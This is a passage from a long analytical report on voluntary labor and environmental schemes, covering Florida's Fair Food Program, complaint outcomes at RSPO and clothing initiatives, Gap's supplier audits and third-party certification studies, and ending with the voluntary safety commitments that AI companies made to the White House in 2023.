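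The growers' resistance collapsed because some of them stood to gain by joining the coalition's program. McDonald's and Taco Bell had committed to buying from farms willing to join. One grower left the exchange to win their business, and the exchange dropped its threat. Pacific Tomato Growers, one of the country's largest, signed up in October 2010, after Whole Foods had stopped buying from it over its past ties to the contractors. More than 90 percent of the exchange's members agreed to take part that year.

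A weaker scheme threatens a stricter one only if customers accept it. Competition between schemes can also raise standards. This may have happened in Bangladesh, where comparisons with the Accord gave the brands in the Alliance a reason to match the Accord's factory rules.

Governments can encourage this by rewarding the stricter scheme. In 2024 a new US Department of Agriculture labor program began offering its largest subsidies to farms that joined the coalition's scheme or one like it. The number of growers hosting the scheme's worker training rose from 15 in the 2022–23 season to 38 in 2023–24. This shows that subsidies can attract farms to a strict scheme, but not that they make rival schemes stricter.

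### A program that workers designed

The coalition's scheme, the Fair Food Program, is a multistakeholder initiative in the broad sense because companies and a workers' organization oversee it together. Its supporters call it "worker-driven" to set it apart from schemes that companies helped design.

The code is based on farmworkers' experience and priorities. Growers have a say in how the rules work in practice because they sit on a working group that can recommend changes. Growers must hire workers directly, because many of the worst abuses in Florida involved outside labor contractors.

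The Fair Food Standards Council, not a commercial auditing firm, monitors the growers. Its staff make announced and unannounced visits, check payroll records and housing, interview at least half the workers present, and answer a 24-hour complaint line. The council is the program's own monitor rather than a third-party auditor, but a grower can't replace it with a more lenient firm.

Fourteen large buyers, including supermarkets and fast-food chains, have signed legally binding contracts with the coalition. They must pay the extra amount, most of which goes to the workers, and stop buying from any grower the program suspends. The program has suspended growers eight times, including six times in its first three seasons and none since 2019.

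The council scores growers' compliance out of 100. The average score was 54 when growers joined, 83 after two seasons and 91 after ten. The early rise is large, but the council has no comparison group and is grading its own program. The later scores also come only from growers that stayed. The number of growers hosting training sessions fell from 27 in the first season to 15 in the seventh. If the lowest-scoring growers left, the average would have risen even if the others had not improved.

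The program's effect on pay is also uncertain. ProPublica puts the potential increase from the extra penny per pound at more than 20 percent. Buyers had paid workers over $50 million in premiums by the 2023–24 season, and the program had handed out about 386,000 booklets on workers' rights, which every worker gets at hiring and at least once a year. That comes to

$50 million ÷ 386,000 ≈ $130 per booklet,

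or about 13 hours' pay at $10 an hour. Some workers probably received several booklets in a season, so the average per person may be higher. Still, a 20 percent raise seems unlikely to be typical from the premium alone. Workers may also have gained from better timekeeping, which makes it harder for supervisors to underpay them.

The best independent evidence comes from *Worker-Driven Social Responsibility and Infant Health* (Rubalcaba and Ortega, 2025), which used US birth records from 2006 to 2018. It found that the program's adoption was associated with fewer low-weight births among foreign-born mothers from Latin America. The Packer's *New Research Links Better Pay and Safer Conditions to Healthier Babies* reports a 10 percent reduction among mothers on the program's farms, but the study describes a wider group, many of whom presumably never worked on those farms. If the 10 percent is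 an average for that whole group, either the effect on farmworkers' babies was much larger or something else was improving these mothers' health at the same time.

The program now covers more than 20,000 workers, but only about 50 of the country's nearly 2 million farms. Growers complain about the cost and paperwork, and some are waiting for more buyers to commit. Most buyers that have joined apply the program to only a few crops. Supporters of the coalition marched about 50 miles to protest outside the home of Wendy's board chair, but the company still hasn't signed. Wendy's has said its suppliers must follow the company's own code of conduct.

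## Can people who are harmed get a remedy through these initiatives?

Florida's farmworker program takes complaints by phone at any hour and can suspend a grower who ignores them. Most initiatives offer far less. In the main study comparing their complaint systems, three clothing schemes got workers some benefit in 41 to 58 percent of the complaints they ruled on. Schemes for palm oil, wood and sugar did so in one of 34 rulings. The families of those who died at Ali Enterprises got money through negotiations with the factory's German customer, not from the scheme that had certified the building.

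### What counts as a remedy

A remedy repairs a harm as far as possible. A worker fired by a factory for joining a union could get the job back with lost wages, and a village that lost its land could get the land back or be paid for it. The company may also have to change the practice that caused the harm. Punishing a company doesn't by itself repair the harm. The Accord's arbitration cases, for example, produced money for factory repairs, which protects workers in the future but doesn't compensate anyone already injured.

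The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which date from 2011, expect initiatives with human rights standards to offer an effective grievance mechanism. This is a procedure through which people who say they were harmed can complain and seek a remedy. *Failures of redress, or when is a grievance mechanism not a grievance mechanism?* lists the eight criteria in the principles:

- Legitimate: the people who might use it trust it, and someone answers for its fairness.
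- Accessible: they know it exists and get help with obstacles such as language, cost or fear of reprisals.
- Predictable: it has clear steps, with a rough time for each.
- Equitable: complainants can get the information and advice they need to argue on fair terms.
- Transparent: it tells the parties how their case is going and the public how well it works.
- Rights-compatible: its outcomes respect international human rights.
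- A source of continuous learning: past complaints help prevent new harm.
- Based on engagement and dialogue: companies that run their own mechanisms consult the people who will use them.

Only the rights-compatibility criterion directly concerns what complainants receive. A scheme could do well on most of the other criteria and still leave nearly all complainants with nothing.

In 2017, MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found complaint procedures at only 18 of 45 initiatives, even counting any procedures that promised no remedy. Many of the initiatives didn't explain how they decided complaints, or report how many they had received and the outcomes.

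Harrison and Wielga (2023), in *Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, searched more widely and found 26 international initiatives with a grievance mechanism. Twenty had published nothing about any complaint. The evidence therefore comes from the other six, which may well handle complaints better than those that publish nothing.

### Two complaints at the palm oil roundtable

RSPO, the palm oil scheme, is one of the more open initiatives. Its staff first check whether a complaint falls under RSPO's rules. The two sides can then try to reach an agreement, with or without a mediator, or RSPO's complaints panel can investigate and rule. The panel can suspend a company's membership or order it to correct a problem, and either side can appeal. InfoSAWIT's *Upholding Global Palm Oil Accountability* (2025) outlines the process.

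On October 16, 2024, the head of Pelanduk, an Indonesian village, filed a complaint against PT Guntung Idamannusa, a subsidiary of the palm oil group Musim Mas. He said the company had cut down oil palms to replant, and that insect pests had then spread and damaged the villagers' coconut trees. He also said the company had supplied pesticide only twice and been slow to answer a request for more. Nine months later, according to RSPO's *Complaints Panel Minutes of Meeting* (2025), the parties had commented on draft instructions for an independent investigator, and RSPO's staff were reviewing the comments.

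The two sides then signed an agreement on November 15, 2025, and the panel closed the case in January 2026, according to Musim Mas's complaint log. The process took about 15 months, a long wait for people who needed help with an insect outbreak. Parties to these cases normally keep settlement terms confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a settlement was good.

A complaint against First Resources, a large palm oil company, took much longer. RSPO received it on March 8, 2021, and kept the complainant's name confidential. The complaint alleged that First Resources controlled another plantation company, FAP Agri, which it hadn't declared and which wasn't an RSPO member. RSPO's rules apply to a member's whole corporate group, but a member that hid an affiliate could clear forest through it and keep its own certificates.

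The panel rejected the claim of hidden control but suspended First Resources for three months over misleading communications, according to the Malaysian Palm Oil Board's *Palm News* (2026). On December 9, 2025, an appeals panel accepted that the company had broken transparency rules but refused to treat four other companies as part of the First Resources group. By then the case had lasted four years and nine months. A suspension may reduce a company's sales, but it doesn't return land or compensate anyone.

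*Why the RSPO's Latest Appeals Decision Puts the Entire RSPO System at Risk*, published by the Forest Peoples Programme, argues that the appeals panel ignored an RSPO rule that treats companies with the same beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls them) as one group. The Forest Peoples Programme campaigns for forest communities, so it is not a neutral source, but RSPO has itself acknowledged that its membership rules don't fully cover such cases and has been revising them.

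At the end of July 2025, RSPO had 18 active complaints. Half were from Indonesia, and the oldest was the First Resources case. InfoSAWIT reports that RSPO has received around 200 complaints in total, which is few for a scheme that certifies a fifth of the world's palm oil. Workers in particular rarely used the complaints system in its early years. Harrison and Wielga found 39 human rights complaints up to April 2020, and only three concerned labor, although the industry employs millions of people. More workers have complained since then.

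### How often complainants got something

Harrison and Wielga sorted every human rights complaint at the six schemes by outcome. Their data end in 2020 or 2021, depending on the scheme.

| Scheme | Complaints | Settled | Ruled on | Upheld | Upheld, with some benefit to the complainant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord (clothing) | 2,027 | 249 | 711 | 410 | 410 |
| Fair Wear Foundation (clothing) | 433 | 38 | 362 | 243 | 206 |
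| Fair Labor Association (clothing) | 66 | 3 | 41 | 25 | 17 |
| RSPO (palm oil) | 39 | 11 | 27 | 11 | 1 |
| FSC (wood) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Bonsucro (sugar) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining complaints fell outside the schemes' rules, so the schemes neither settled nor ruled on them. This was true of more than half of the complaints to the Accord, which could deal only with health and safety.

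Among complaints that the schemes ruled on, the Accord's workers got something 58 percent of the time and RSPO's complainants 4 percent. The gap nearly disappears if one counts all complaints and assumes that every settlement brought some benefit:

RSPO: (1 + 11) ÷ 39 ≈ 31 percent

Accord: (410 + 249) ÷ 2,027 ≈ 33 percent.

In one case at the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), the complaints panel found child labor and improper wage deductions on an Indonesian plantation, then closed the case after a private settlement. The panel published nothing about what the workers received.

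The best results are also the hardest to check, because the Accord and the Fair Wear Foundation, a scheme for clothing brands, kept complainants' names secret to protect workers who feared reprisals. Harrison and Wielga therefore had to rely on what the two schemes reported. At the Fair Labor Association, they could talk to complainants or other people who knew the case. They checked 19 of the 25 complaints that the association had upheld, all of which had led to a plan for putting things right. In eight of the 19, the complainants had received nothing, which is a reason for some caution about the Accord's reported record of always following through.

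Most of the benefits were partial. When a factory in Guatemala closed, it reportedly paid its workers less than 10 percent of what it owed them. After the workers complained to the Fair Labor Association, two companies that had bought from the factory, Gap and Hanesbrands, added enough to bring the total to nearly half, but the workers got nothing for the time they had spent waiting.

A factory in the Dominican Republic fired six workers in 2013 for trying to form a union. An investigator upheld their complaint, and the factory rehired them. Less than a year after the case closed, the union complained again, saying that managers were trying to drive its new members out. The second investigation didn't uphold that claim, and the dispute went on for years. Cases like this led Harrison and Wielga to stop trying to decide which remedies were "effective", because the answer depended on when they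 assessed the case.

### Why palm oil and wood complaints rarely led to a remedy

The most likely reason for the difference is that the complaints are against different parties. Workers who complain to a clothing scheme are usually complaining about a factory, and the scheme's members are that factory's customers, so they can threaten to take their orders elsewhere. At RSPO, FSC and Bonsucro, people complain about the members themselves. The most these schemes can do is expel a member, after which they have no power over it.

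RSPO upheld 11 complaints. Two of the companies involved quit RSPO, and two sold the disputed plantation to a company outside the scheme. RSPO suspended two more, one of which later complied and returned. In four cases the company stayed and the complainants still got nothing. One of those companies, Golden Veroleum in Liberia, faced a complaint in 2012. The panel ruled in 2016 that it had expanded onto community land without consent, but the company still hadn't acted when Harrison and Wielga studied the case.

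The one complaint that brought a benefit also came from Liberia. In 2013 a local group complained that Equatorial Palm Oil was about to expand onto a community's land. After the panel's ruling, the company stopped at the boundary, mapped it with the community and promised not to cross it without consent. The community kept its land, but residents say the company then laid off the complainants who worked on its plantation and told them it wouldn't rehire them until it got the land.

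FSC upheld six complaints and expelled the company in each case. It later readmitted one, the timber company Danzer, after it changed its practices and made some amends. Expulsion protects the value of the FSC label, but villagers may be worse off if the company no longer has to follow any standard. FSC has acknowledged that it didn't design its system to provide remedies. RSPO's rules have a similar emphasis. The stated purpose of its complaints procedure is to resolve alleged breaches of its standards fairly.

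In 2011, Cambodian villagers complained to Bonsucro that the sugar company Mitr Phol had violently driven them off their land. The company left the scheme, which ended the complaint, and later rejoined. The villagers filed again in 2016, and Bonsucro rejected the case because the evictions had happened before the company became a member. Bonsucro has since reformed its procedure, but the outside body that handles its complaints has funding for only three rulings a year.

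Publicity matters too, because people can't use a procedure they have never heard of. The Fair Wear Foundation posted phone numbers in factories, and its staff took calls in local languages. It closed complaints in 6.9 months on average, compared with 22.4 months at RSPO. The Accord handed out booklets with its phone number at meetings for all workers. The Fair Labor Association did less to publicize its procedure and dealt mainly with unions, so it received no complaints from China and few from Vietnam, where independent unions don't legitimately exist.

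Brands' power over factories is less useful when a brand's own rushed orders caused the problem, because the scheme then has to confront a member it depends on. The Fair Wear Foundation has a procedure for investigating the brand's role, but nobody seems to have tested how well it works.

The UN criteria don't cover any of this, so a good score on them is weak evidence that complainants get anything. RSPO, Bonsucro and the Fair Wear Foundation all say they revised their procedures to match the criteria, and RSPO scores among the best of all initiatives on criteria such as transparency and accessibility.

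### Who paid the Ali Enterprises families?

Within a year of the fire in Karachi, more than 200 survivors and relatives had formed an association to seek compensation and safer factories. They had no obvious way to get money from SA8000, the scheme that had certified the factory. ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* explains that such schemes generally let workers complain about factory conditions, which isn't the same as letting them challenge a bad audit. The families therefore pursued the buyer, KiK, and the auditor, RINA, directly.

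KiK paid $1 million in emergency relief soon after the fire. In September 2016 it agreed to pay another $5.15 million for lost income and medical care, after negotiations with the union federation IndustriALL and the Clean Clothes Campaign. The International Labour Organization brought the two sides together. With about 260 people dead and 30 injured, the second payment came to an average of roughly

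$5.15 million ÷ 290 ≈ $18,000 per victim.

In March 2015 four members of the association also sued KiK in Dortmund, Germany, for compensation and an apology. KiK denied responsibility and blamed arson, for which a Karachi court later sentenced two men to death. In August 2016 the Dortmund court accepted jurisdiction and granted the claimants legal aid, a rare success for foreign workers suing a buyer. But in January 2019 it dismissed the case because the claim had come too late under Pakistani law, so it never decided whether a retailer is responsible for fire safety at its supplier.

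RINA paid nothing through any of the channels the families tried. In September 2015, lawyers for 180 families asked it to enter mediation, but the talks ended after an initial meeting because RINA ruled out compensation. Italian prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation and ordered an independent assessment by fire experts.

In 2018 the association and several labor groups filed a complaint against RINA with Italy's OECD contact point. Every government that has adopted the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must run one of these offices. They hear complaints and offer mediation but can't order anyone to pay. The mediation produced a draft settlement that included money for the families, but RINA refused to sign it.

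The money came from negotiation, but the lawsuit may have helped. KiK reached its agreement within two weeks of the Dortmund court's decision to hear the case. The talks had begun earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that the decision influenced KiK, but a company has more reason to settle when a court might otherwise decide the outcome. KiK also sells to the public under its own name and faced pressure from campaigners, while few shoppers have heard of RINA. Few other injured workers can count on such pressure. The fire made news around the world, whereas someone who loses a hand in a machine has to rely on the ordinary procedure.

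### Are complaints useful even when nobody gets compensation?

Defenders of these procedures reply that complaints reveal problems that audits miss, and that fixing those problems protects many people besides the complainant. Some evidence supports this. After reports of labor abuse at FGV, a large Malaysian palm oil company, RSPO's panel told auditors in 2022 to check every labor rule in each audit of the company. RSPO also had the auditors inspected more often.

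But FGV is a weak example of a complaint channel revealing abuse, because the case began with an article in The Wall Street Journal. In July 2025 the case was still under monitoring, and RSPO was waiting for another document from the company.

The clothing schemes offer better support. The Accord rejected more than a thousand complaints unrelated to safety. Many rejected complaints about pay or dismissal would be good evidence of other problems in the factories. Unions in Turkey and India told Harrison and Wielga that the Fair Labor Association was a useful ally because local courts and labor ministries didn't listen to them. Nearly all the complainants Harrison and Wielga interviewed said they would use it again, including those unhappy with the result.

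However, information is useful only if it reaches someone who will act on it, and most schemes with a complaint procedure publish nothing about their cases. People who provide information also risk retaliation. In February 2025 a plantation worker in Sumatra told RSPO that his employer had moved him to another department as punishment for speaking to auditors, according to RSPO's *Minutes of the Complaints Panel meeting* (2025). If people lose their jobs for complaining and get nothing in return, it is unfair to count what they reveal as a success for the scheme.

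A company's own complaint line is not clearly a substitute for an initiative's. Oxfam (2026) observes that many existing systems serve mainly to show compliance and are ineffective at delivering remedies. It advises companies to connect their lines with those of initiatives so that they learn of risks early and can provide a remedy.

RSPO has been considering larger changes. In 2022 it hired a consultancy to review its procedure. The Remedy Project's *Recommendations Report* (2025) proposed time limits for each stage, an early check for the risk of retaliation, and a dedicated team to verify that companies do what they promised. It also proposed sending cases straight to investigation, rather than negotiation, when one side is much weaker than the other.

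Those changes would help with delay and with promises that companies don't keep. Another proposal could make things harder for complainants, because most would have to try the company's own procedure first unless they could show that it was futile, unfair or dangerous. A company that lost could still quit RSPO or sell the plantation, however quickly the panel ruled.

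## Which design features go with better conduct?

A failing grade on a labor audit did not improve a Gap clothing supplier's next result until Gap began threatening to stop buying from factories that kept failing. After that, a failing grade raised a factory's chance of passing its next audit by 22 percentage points. Few other design features have evidence this good. The evidence on outside audits is mixed, and hardly any research isolates the effect of publishing results. Most studies compare whole programs that differ in several ways, so they can't show which feature mattered.

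### Why members break the rules

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) compares a voluntary environmental program to a private club. Instead of paying dues, members do more for the environment than the law requires. In return, they can use the program's name to win over customers, regulators and neighbors. But a company that joins and then does nothing can use the name too, which Potoski and Prakash call shirking. If enough members shirk, the name loses its value even for the companies that did the work.

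Potoski and Prakash list three checks on shirking: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. They don't think any single mix suits every program, and all three checks cost money. The checks also depend on each other. An audit has no consequences for a shirker if nobody acts on the report, and a program can't punish violations it never finds.

Stricter rules improve a program's reputation, but they also make membership more expensive, so fewer firms join. In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms that pollute equally, a strict program might attract 10 firms that each cut their pollution by 20 percent, which would reduce the industry's total by 2 percent. A lax program might attract 60 firms that each cut theirs by 4 percent, which would reduce the total by 2.4 percent. The lax program achieves more if all its members comply, but if half of them make no cuts, the total falls by only 1.2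 percent.

The strict program may also attract mainly firms that were already clean, and so change little. Potoski and Prakash point out that a program can sometimes achieve more by recruiting dirty firms. LEED, a certificate for green buildings, offers four levels of strictness, from Certified to Platinum, rather than one. Besides putting firms off, strictness affects a program's legitimacy, which is part of what members join to get, as Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021) note in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?*

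Some members intend to follow the rules but fail to. Small firms in particular may join because a customer insists, then find they lack the staff or knowledge to do what they promised. If that is the usual problem, training should work better than threats. Many researchers and companies now favor this cooperative approach for suppliers, partly because they fear threats destroy trust. Gap tried both approaches, one after the other.

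### A failing grade with and without a threat

Gap's auditors, most of whom are its own staff, visit each supplier about once a year and check for more than 700 kinds of violation. A factory starts with a full score and loses points for each violation, more for serious ones. A computer calculates the total after the auditor has left, and a factory that scores below a fixed cutoff fails. Managers aren't allowed to lobby for a better grade.

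Until 2016, Gap's compliance staff gave factories with failing grades closer attention and more help, but those factories rarely lost any business. Gap kept offering help after that, but from mid-2016 the managers who placed its orders also warned failing factories that they could lose Gap as a customer. Factories usually got a second chance, but Gap dropped many more of those that failed twice in a row.

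In *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) used a regression discontinuity to estimate how failing an audit affected a factory's later scores. They compared the later scores of factories just below the cutoff with those of factories just above it. Chance events, such as a worker leaving boxes in front of an exit on the day of the audit, largely decide which side a borderline factory lands on.

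| Period | What failing brought | Effect on next score | 95% confidence interval | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 (old scoring scale) | Extra help | −1.2 points | −4.0 to 1.6 | 1,164 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Extra help | −2.2 points | −19.6 to 15.1 | 172 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Extra help and a threat | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 | 275 |

The 11.6-point gain equals 0.8 standard deviations. Under the new scoring scale, the share of failing factories that passed their next audit also rose, from 64 percent before the threats began to 85 percent afterwards.

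The 2015–2016 estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect without threats. The convincing evidence that help alone had no effect comes from 2010–2014, when Gap used a different scale, so the two periods need to be compared in standard deviations. The top of the 2010–2014 interval, 1.6 points, was about 0.14 standard deviations, far below 0.8.

Factories on both sides of the cutoff got a list of their violations and a plan for fixing them, so the comparison tests only the extra attention that came with failing and can't show that help is useless. The threat also came with help, and without it might not have worked on managers who didn't know how to fix the problem. In Boudreau's trial in Bangladesh, which likewise combined training with a threat of suspension, only factories that were already well managed improved.

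A threat also gives managers more reason to deceive auditors. Amengual and Distelhorst therefore repeated the analysis using only audits by Better Work, a program run by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's private-sector arm. Its inspectors arrive unannounced and generally don't know how Gap grades factories. In these audits, failing under threat raised the next score by 29 points. But this estimate used only 38 audits and has a confidence interval of about 5 to 53 points, so it is better evidence for the direction of the main result than for its size. It also can't rule out that managers deceived Better Work with false records.

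A factory that fails badly might try harder than one near the cutoff, or might give up. The comparison between periods also assumes that nothing else increased the effect of a failing grade after 2016. Gap's managers said in interviews that the threat was the only major change, and the result held when Amengual and Distelhorst excluded Bangladesh, where the Accord and the Alliance were active. Still, the threat came from a new management team, which could have made other changes too.

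Other brands may not be able to copy Gap, which often buys more than a third of a factory's output and had worked with half of its suppliers for over six years. Failing under threat raised scores by about 26 points among those long-standing suppliers, but by under 4 points among newer ones, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Bangladesh's clothing industry, the average buyer-supplier relationship lasts only two years. The final version of the study, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance*, adds that suppliers responded more when they had more competitors within Gap's supply chain.

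Even at Gap, the improvement was partial. Factories that failed an audit after the threats began averaged 21.6 violations in that audit and 16.3 in the next. The most serious violations fell by a larger proportion, from 0.8 per factory to 0.2. Once a factory passes, the threat ends, and the factory may no longer have a reason to keep improving.

### Buyers that don't reward improvement

If losing orders makes factories improve, winning more orders should too. The Fair Labor Association asks its member brands to show that their orders reflect suppliers' labor performance. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin 2019) tested whether one respected brand's orders did. The brand, which the paper calls "Active", is a North American maker of sports clothing and equipment that takes part in multistakeholder initiatives. The study matched Active's audit records with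 all 6,403 orders the company placed with suppliers between January 2012 and June 2015.

Factories did not get more orders when their labor standards improved, and may have gotten more when standards worsened. When a factory moved from the better half of suppliers to the worse half, its orders the next season were $243,000 higher on average (95 percent confidence interval $21,000 to $465,000). That is a large difference, since the average supplier got about $400,000 of orders a season. The link was not significant in some versions of the analysis, but in none did improvement bring more orders. Lower prices and faster deliveries didn't explain the pattern.

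In October 2014, auditors found that one of Active's largest clothing suppliers had falsified records to hide Sunday work. Active's compliance staff pressed the factory's managers to change, while Active's buyers placed $2.3 million of orders with it over the next three months. The factory then fixed all but one of its violations, but Active dropped it the next year over quality and late deliveries.

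Active sometimes dropped factories for bad conditions, and suppliers with more violations were more likely to be dropped. Of the 13 it dropped, 10 came from the worse half. It had no response between advising a supplier and dropping it, which Amengual and colleagues call the "missing middle". They blame inflexible relationships with suppliers, which made it hard to move orders around. This complicates the finding about Gap, because a long relationship makes the threat of losing it stronger but can also make a buyer less able to act.

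The Active study is weaker causal evidence than the Gap study. It compares each factory with itself over time, so a factory might have broken overtime rules because it expected large orders, rather than receiving large orders despite breaking the rules. Under either explanation, though, factories get no reward for improving.

### Do outside audits help?

Comparisons across programs suggest that members behave worse when they monitor themselves. Darnall and Sides (2008) combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programs, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to EPOnline's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*, firms outside the programs performed 7.7 percent better than members overall, and 24 percent better than members of programs that relied on self-monitoring. Darnall said the lack of outside checks let some members take credit without doing the work.

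That may be right, but these figures can't establish it, because self-monitored programs also had different goals, penalties and members from certified ones. If an industry with a pollution problem sets up a program without audits, its members will show poor results whether or not the missing audits matter. A later dissertation, *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, also concluded from a meta-analysis that differences in program design can explain why studies disagree about whether these programs work. It has the same difficulty separating the effects of different features.

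Researchers have studied outside audits most in ISO 14001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards for industry, launched the program in the mid-1990s. By 2010, it had 250,000 certified sites in 155 countries. To be certified, a site must have a system for setting environmental goals and checking progress toward them. The standard sets no limit on how much a site may pollute, and the audit results can stay private.

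Potoski and Prakash report that certified sites improved modestly in studies from the United States, Japan, Turkey, Israel and India, but their review includes their own research, and the studies vary in quality. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado warn in a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that some early studies relied on surveys of managers who had probably chosen the program themselves. The two most systematic studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Michael Toffel, found that certified American sites cut pollution more than others. Another study found no link between certification and lower emissions.

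Selection effects are a problem here. Responsible Care offers a better test because its trade association made certification compulsory for all members from 2005. The association modeled the certification on ISO 14001 and required companies to have accredited auditing firms check their headquarters and plants, and to renew the certificate every three years. Researchers could therefore see whether members' conduct changed when the requirement took effect, compared with chemical plants outside the program.

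*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, in its final version (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It used instrumental variables to account for selection into the program and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used data from 1,136 sites over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents either.

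Several plausible reasons could explain this. The auditors checked management systems, not emissions, so a plant could pass without polluting less. Much of what the program asked for also became legally required, with laws and regulations covering 13 percent of its original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, according to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, suggest that companies already had good reasons of their own to prevent accidents. The program's early safety gains seem to have leveled off before certification began, or other companies had caught up.

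Certification did nothing to make expulsion more believable, either, so a bad audit was unlikely to cost a company its membership.

In the Gujarat trial, plants cut pollution once they no longer chose or paid their auditors, but they also faced a regulator that could close them. Responsible Care certification carried no such threat, and the auditing firms worked for the companies they inspected. The two results suggest that who controls the auditor and what happens after a bad report matter more than whether the auditor comes from outside.

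Evidence on certification elsewhere is similarly thin. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found only 37 relevant studies of schemes that certify goods and services. Fourteen of them used credible methods, and six of those found environmental or social benefits.

### Does publishing results help without other checks?

The studies of American chemical plants can't isolate the effect of public disclosure, because members and non-members of Responsible Care and 33/50 all had to report their releases to the same public register. Comparing the two groups shows only what membership added to disclosure.

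Under India's Green Rating Project, an environmental group graded companies and published the grades, but had no power to fine or expel anyone. Potoski and Prakash cite a 2008 study that found significant improvement among the dirtiest pulp and paper mills but not the cleanest. Embarrassment over bad public grades could explain this, but the dirtiest mills also had the most room to improve cheaply. The group also had to examine the mills before grading them, so the study shows the combined effect of grading and publishing without formal penalties, not the effect of publishing alone.

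The favorable ISO 14001 studies are evidence for the opposite combination, audits without publication. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues describes them as a sign that audits can improve conduct even when the results aren't made public. Because of the selection problem, that is only a possibility. None of the voluntary-scheme studies discussed here compares similar companies that undergo the same audits but differ in whether their results are published.

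A rule that requires openness can also go unenforced. Responsible Care told members to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organization, phoned 192 of their sites with nine questions about those policies, and only about a tenth answered all nine. The chemical industry added voluntary peer reviews in 1996. When the group repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the sites were willing and able to give the required information, according to a 2014 paper by Li and colleagues.

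Publishing results also works only if readers act on them. In an experiment Potoski and Prakash describe, women were more likely to buy clothes when they learned the makers belonged to a program to reduce water pollution. The information had no effect on men or on outlet-store shoppers. Even shoppers who care may leave it to others to pay more. A large buyer or a regulator can act alone, which may be why disclosure to one of them often matters more than disclosure to the public.

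### The threat of regulation

Companies often join voluntary programs to avoid a law. Suppose a new law would cost a firm $10 million, and the firm thinks there is a 30 percent chance of it passing. If a voluntary effort would remove that risk, the firm should be willing to spend up to

0.30 × $10 million = $3 million.

If the chance falls to 5 percent, the effort is worth only $500,000. The chocolate companies behaved much as this simple model predicts once the labeling law was no longer under consideration.

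After reviewing studies from several countries, Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programs work best when mandatory rules are a real possibility and the government checks what members say they have done. Their evidence is strongest on who joins. Members tend to be larger, release more toxic chemicals and face more regulation than other firms. This shows that regulatory pressure attracts members, but not that it makes them keep their promises. The effect of a threatened law on conduct is hard to isolate, because researchers can't assign the threat at random, and when lawmakers are angry at an industry, its customers and investors often are too.

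A program can also weaken the pressure that makes it work. The 33/50 program had promised no special treatment, but Potoski and Prakash cite research by Innes and Sam showing that government inspections of members fell by 6.6 percent after the program began, while inspections of other firms rose by 8 percent.

When researchers find an effect, it is usually small. Coglianese and Nash think voluntary programs can be at best a modest supplement to regulation. In 2007, Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, put the apparent limit on the effect of energy and carbon dioxide programs at about 5 percent. Larger incentives brought in more firms but did little to increase each firm's reductions.

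These conclusions mostly concern government programs that offer publicity or advice and punish nobody, so other voluntary schemes may achieve more. The soy moratorium, which punished farmers who broke the rule, had a much larger estimated effect.

### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

The table ranks the features by how strong the evidence is that they improve conduct. Only the top two have good causal evidence in their favor, and credible studies have found no effect for the bottom two.

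| Feature | Best evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of lost business | Gap's suppliers after 2016, supported by Boudreau's trial | Causal, but both combined the threat with help |
| Auditors the inspected firm can't choose or pay | The Gujarat trial | Causal, but part of a package and backed by law |
| Threat of regulation | Reviews of many programs, and who joins them | Correlation and case histories |
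| Published results | Indian paper mills | One favorable study that doesn't isolate publishing |
| Stricter rules | Comparisons of programs with different standards | Correlation, and strict rules may reduce membership |
| Certification by an auditor the firm pays | Responsible Care after 2005 | Causal estimates of no average effect, against favorable correlations for ISO 14001 |
| Extra help without a threat | Gap's suppliers before 2016 | Causal estimate of almost no effect |

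The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgment. Disclosure ranks low because researchers have hardly tested it, so better studies could easily move it up. Certification is different, because researchers have tested it in the industry where it should have had plenty of room to help, and members' pollution didn't fall any faster than other companies'.

The evidence for the top two features comes from suppliers and plants under pressure from someone more powerful. None of the studies tested a scheme in which large companies must discipline one another, or one in which the company making the promise has no customer big enough to threaten it.

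## Have AI companies kept their safety pledges?

No customer can threaten a large AI company the way Gap could threaten a clothing supplier. Still, since 2023 the leading companies have promised governments that they would test their models for dangers, guard them against theft, and stop if the risks became too great. They have mostly done the parts that were cheap or good for business. Of the 20 companies that promised in 2024 to publish a safety policy, 12 did. But according to a panel of outside experts, four of the leading companies had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause by mid-2026.

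### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The text, the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to:

- look for dangerous behavior in their models, with help from outside experts (known as red-teaming)
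- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that someone would need to steal to run a copy
- reward outsiders who find flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
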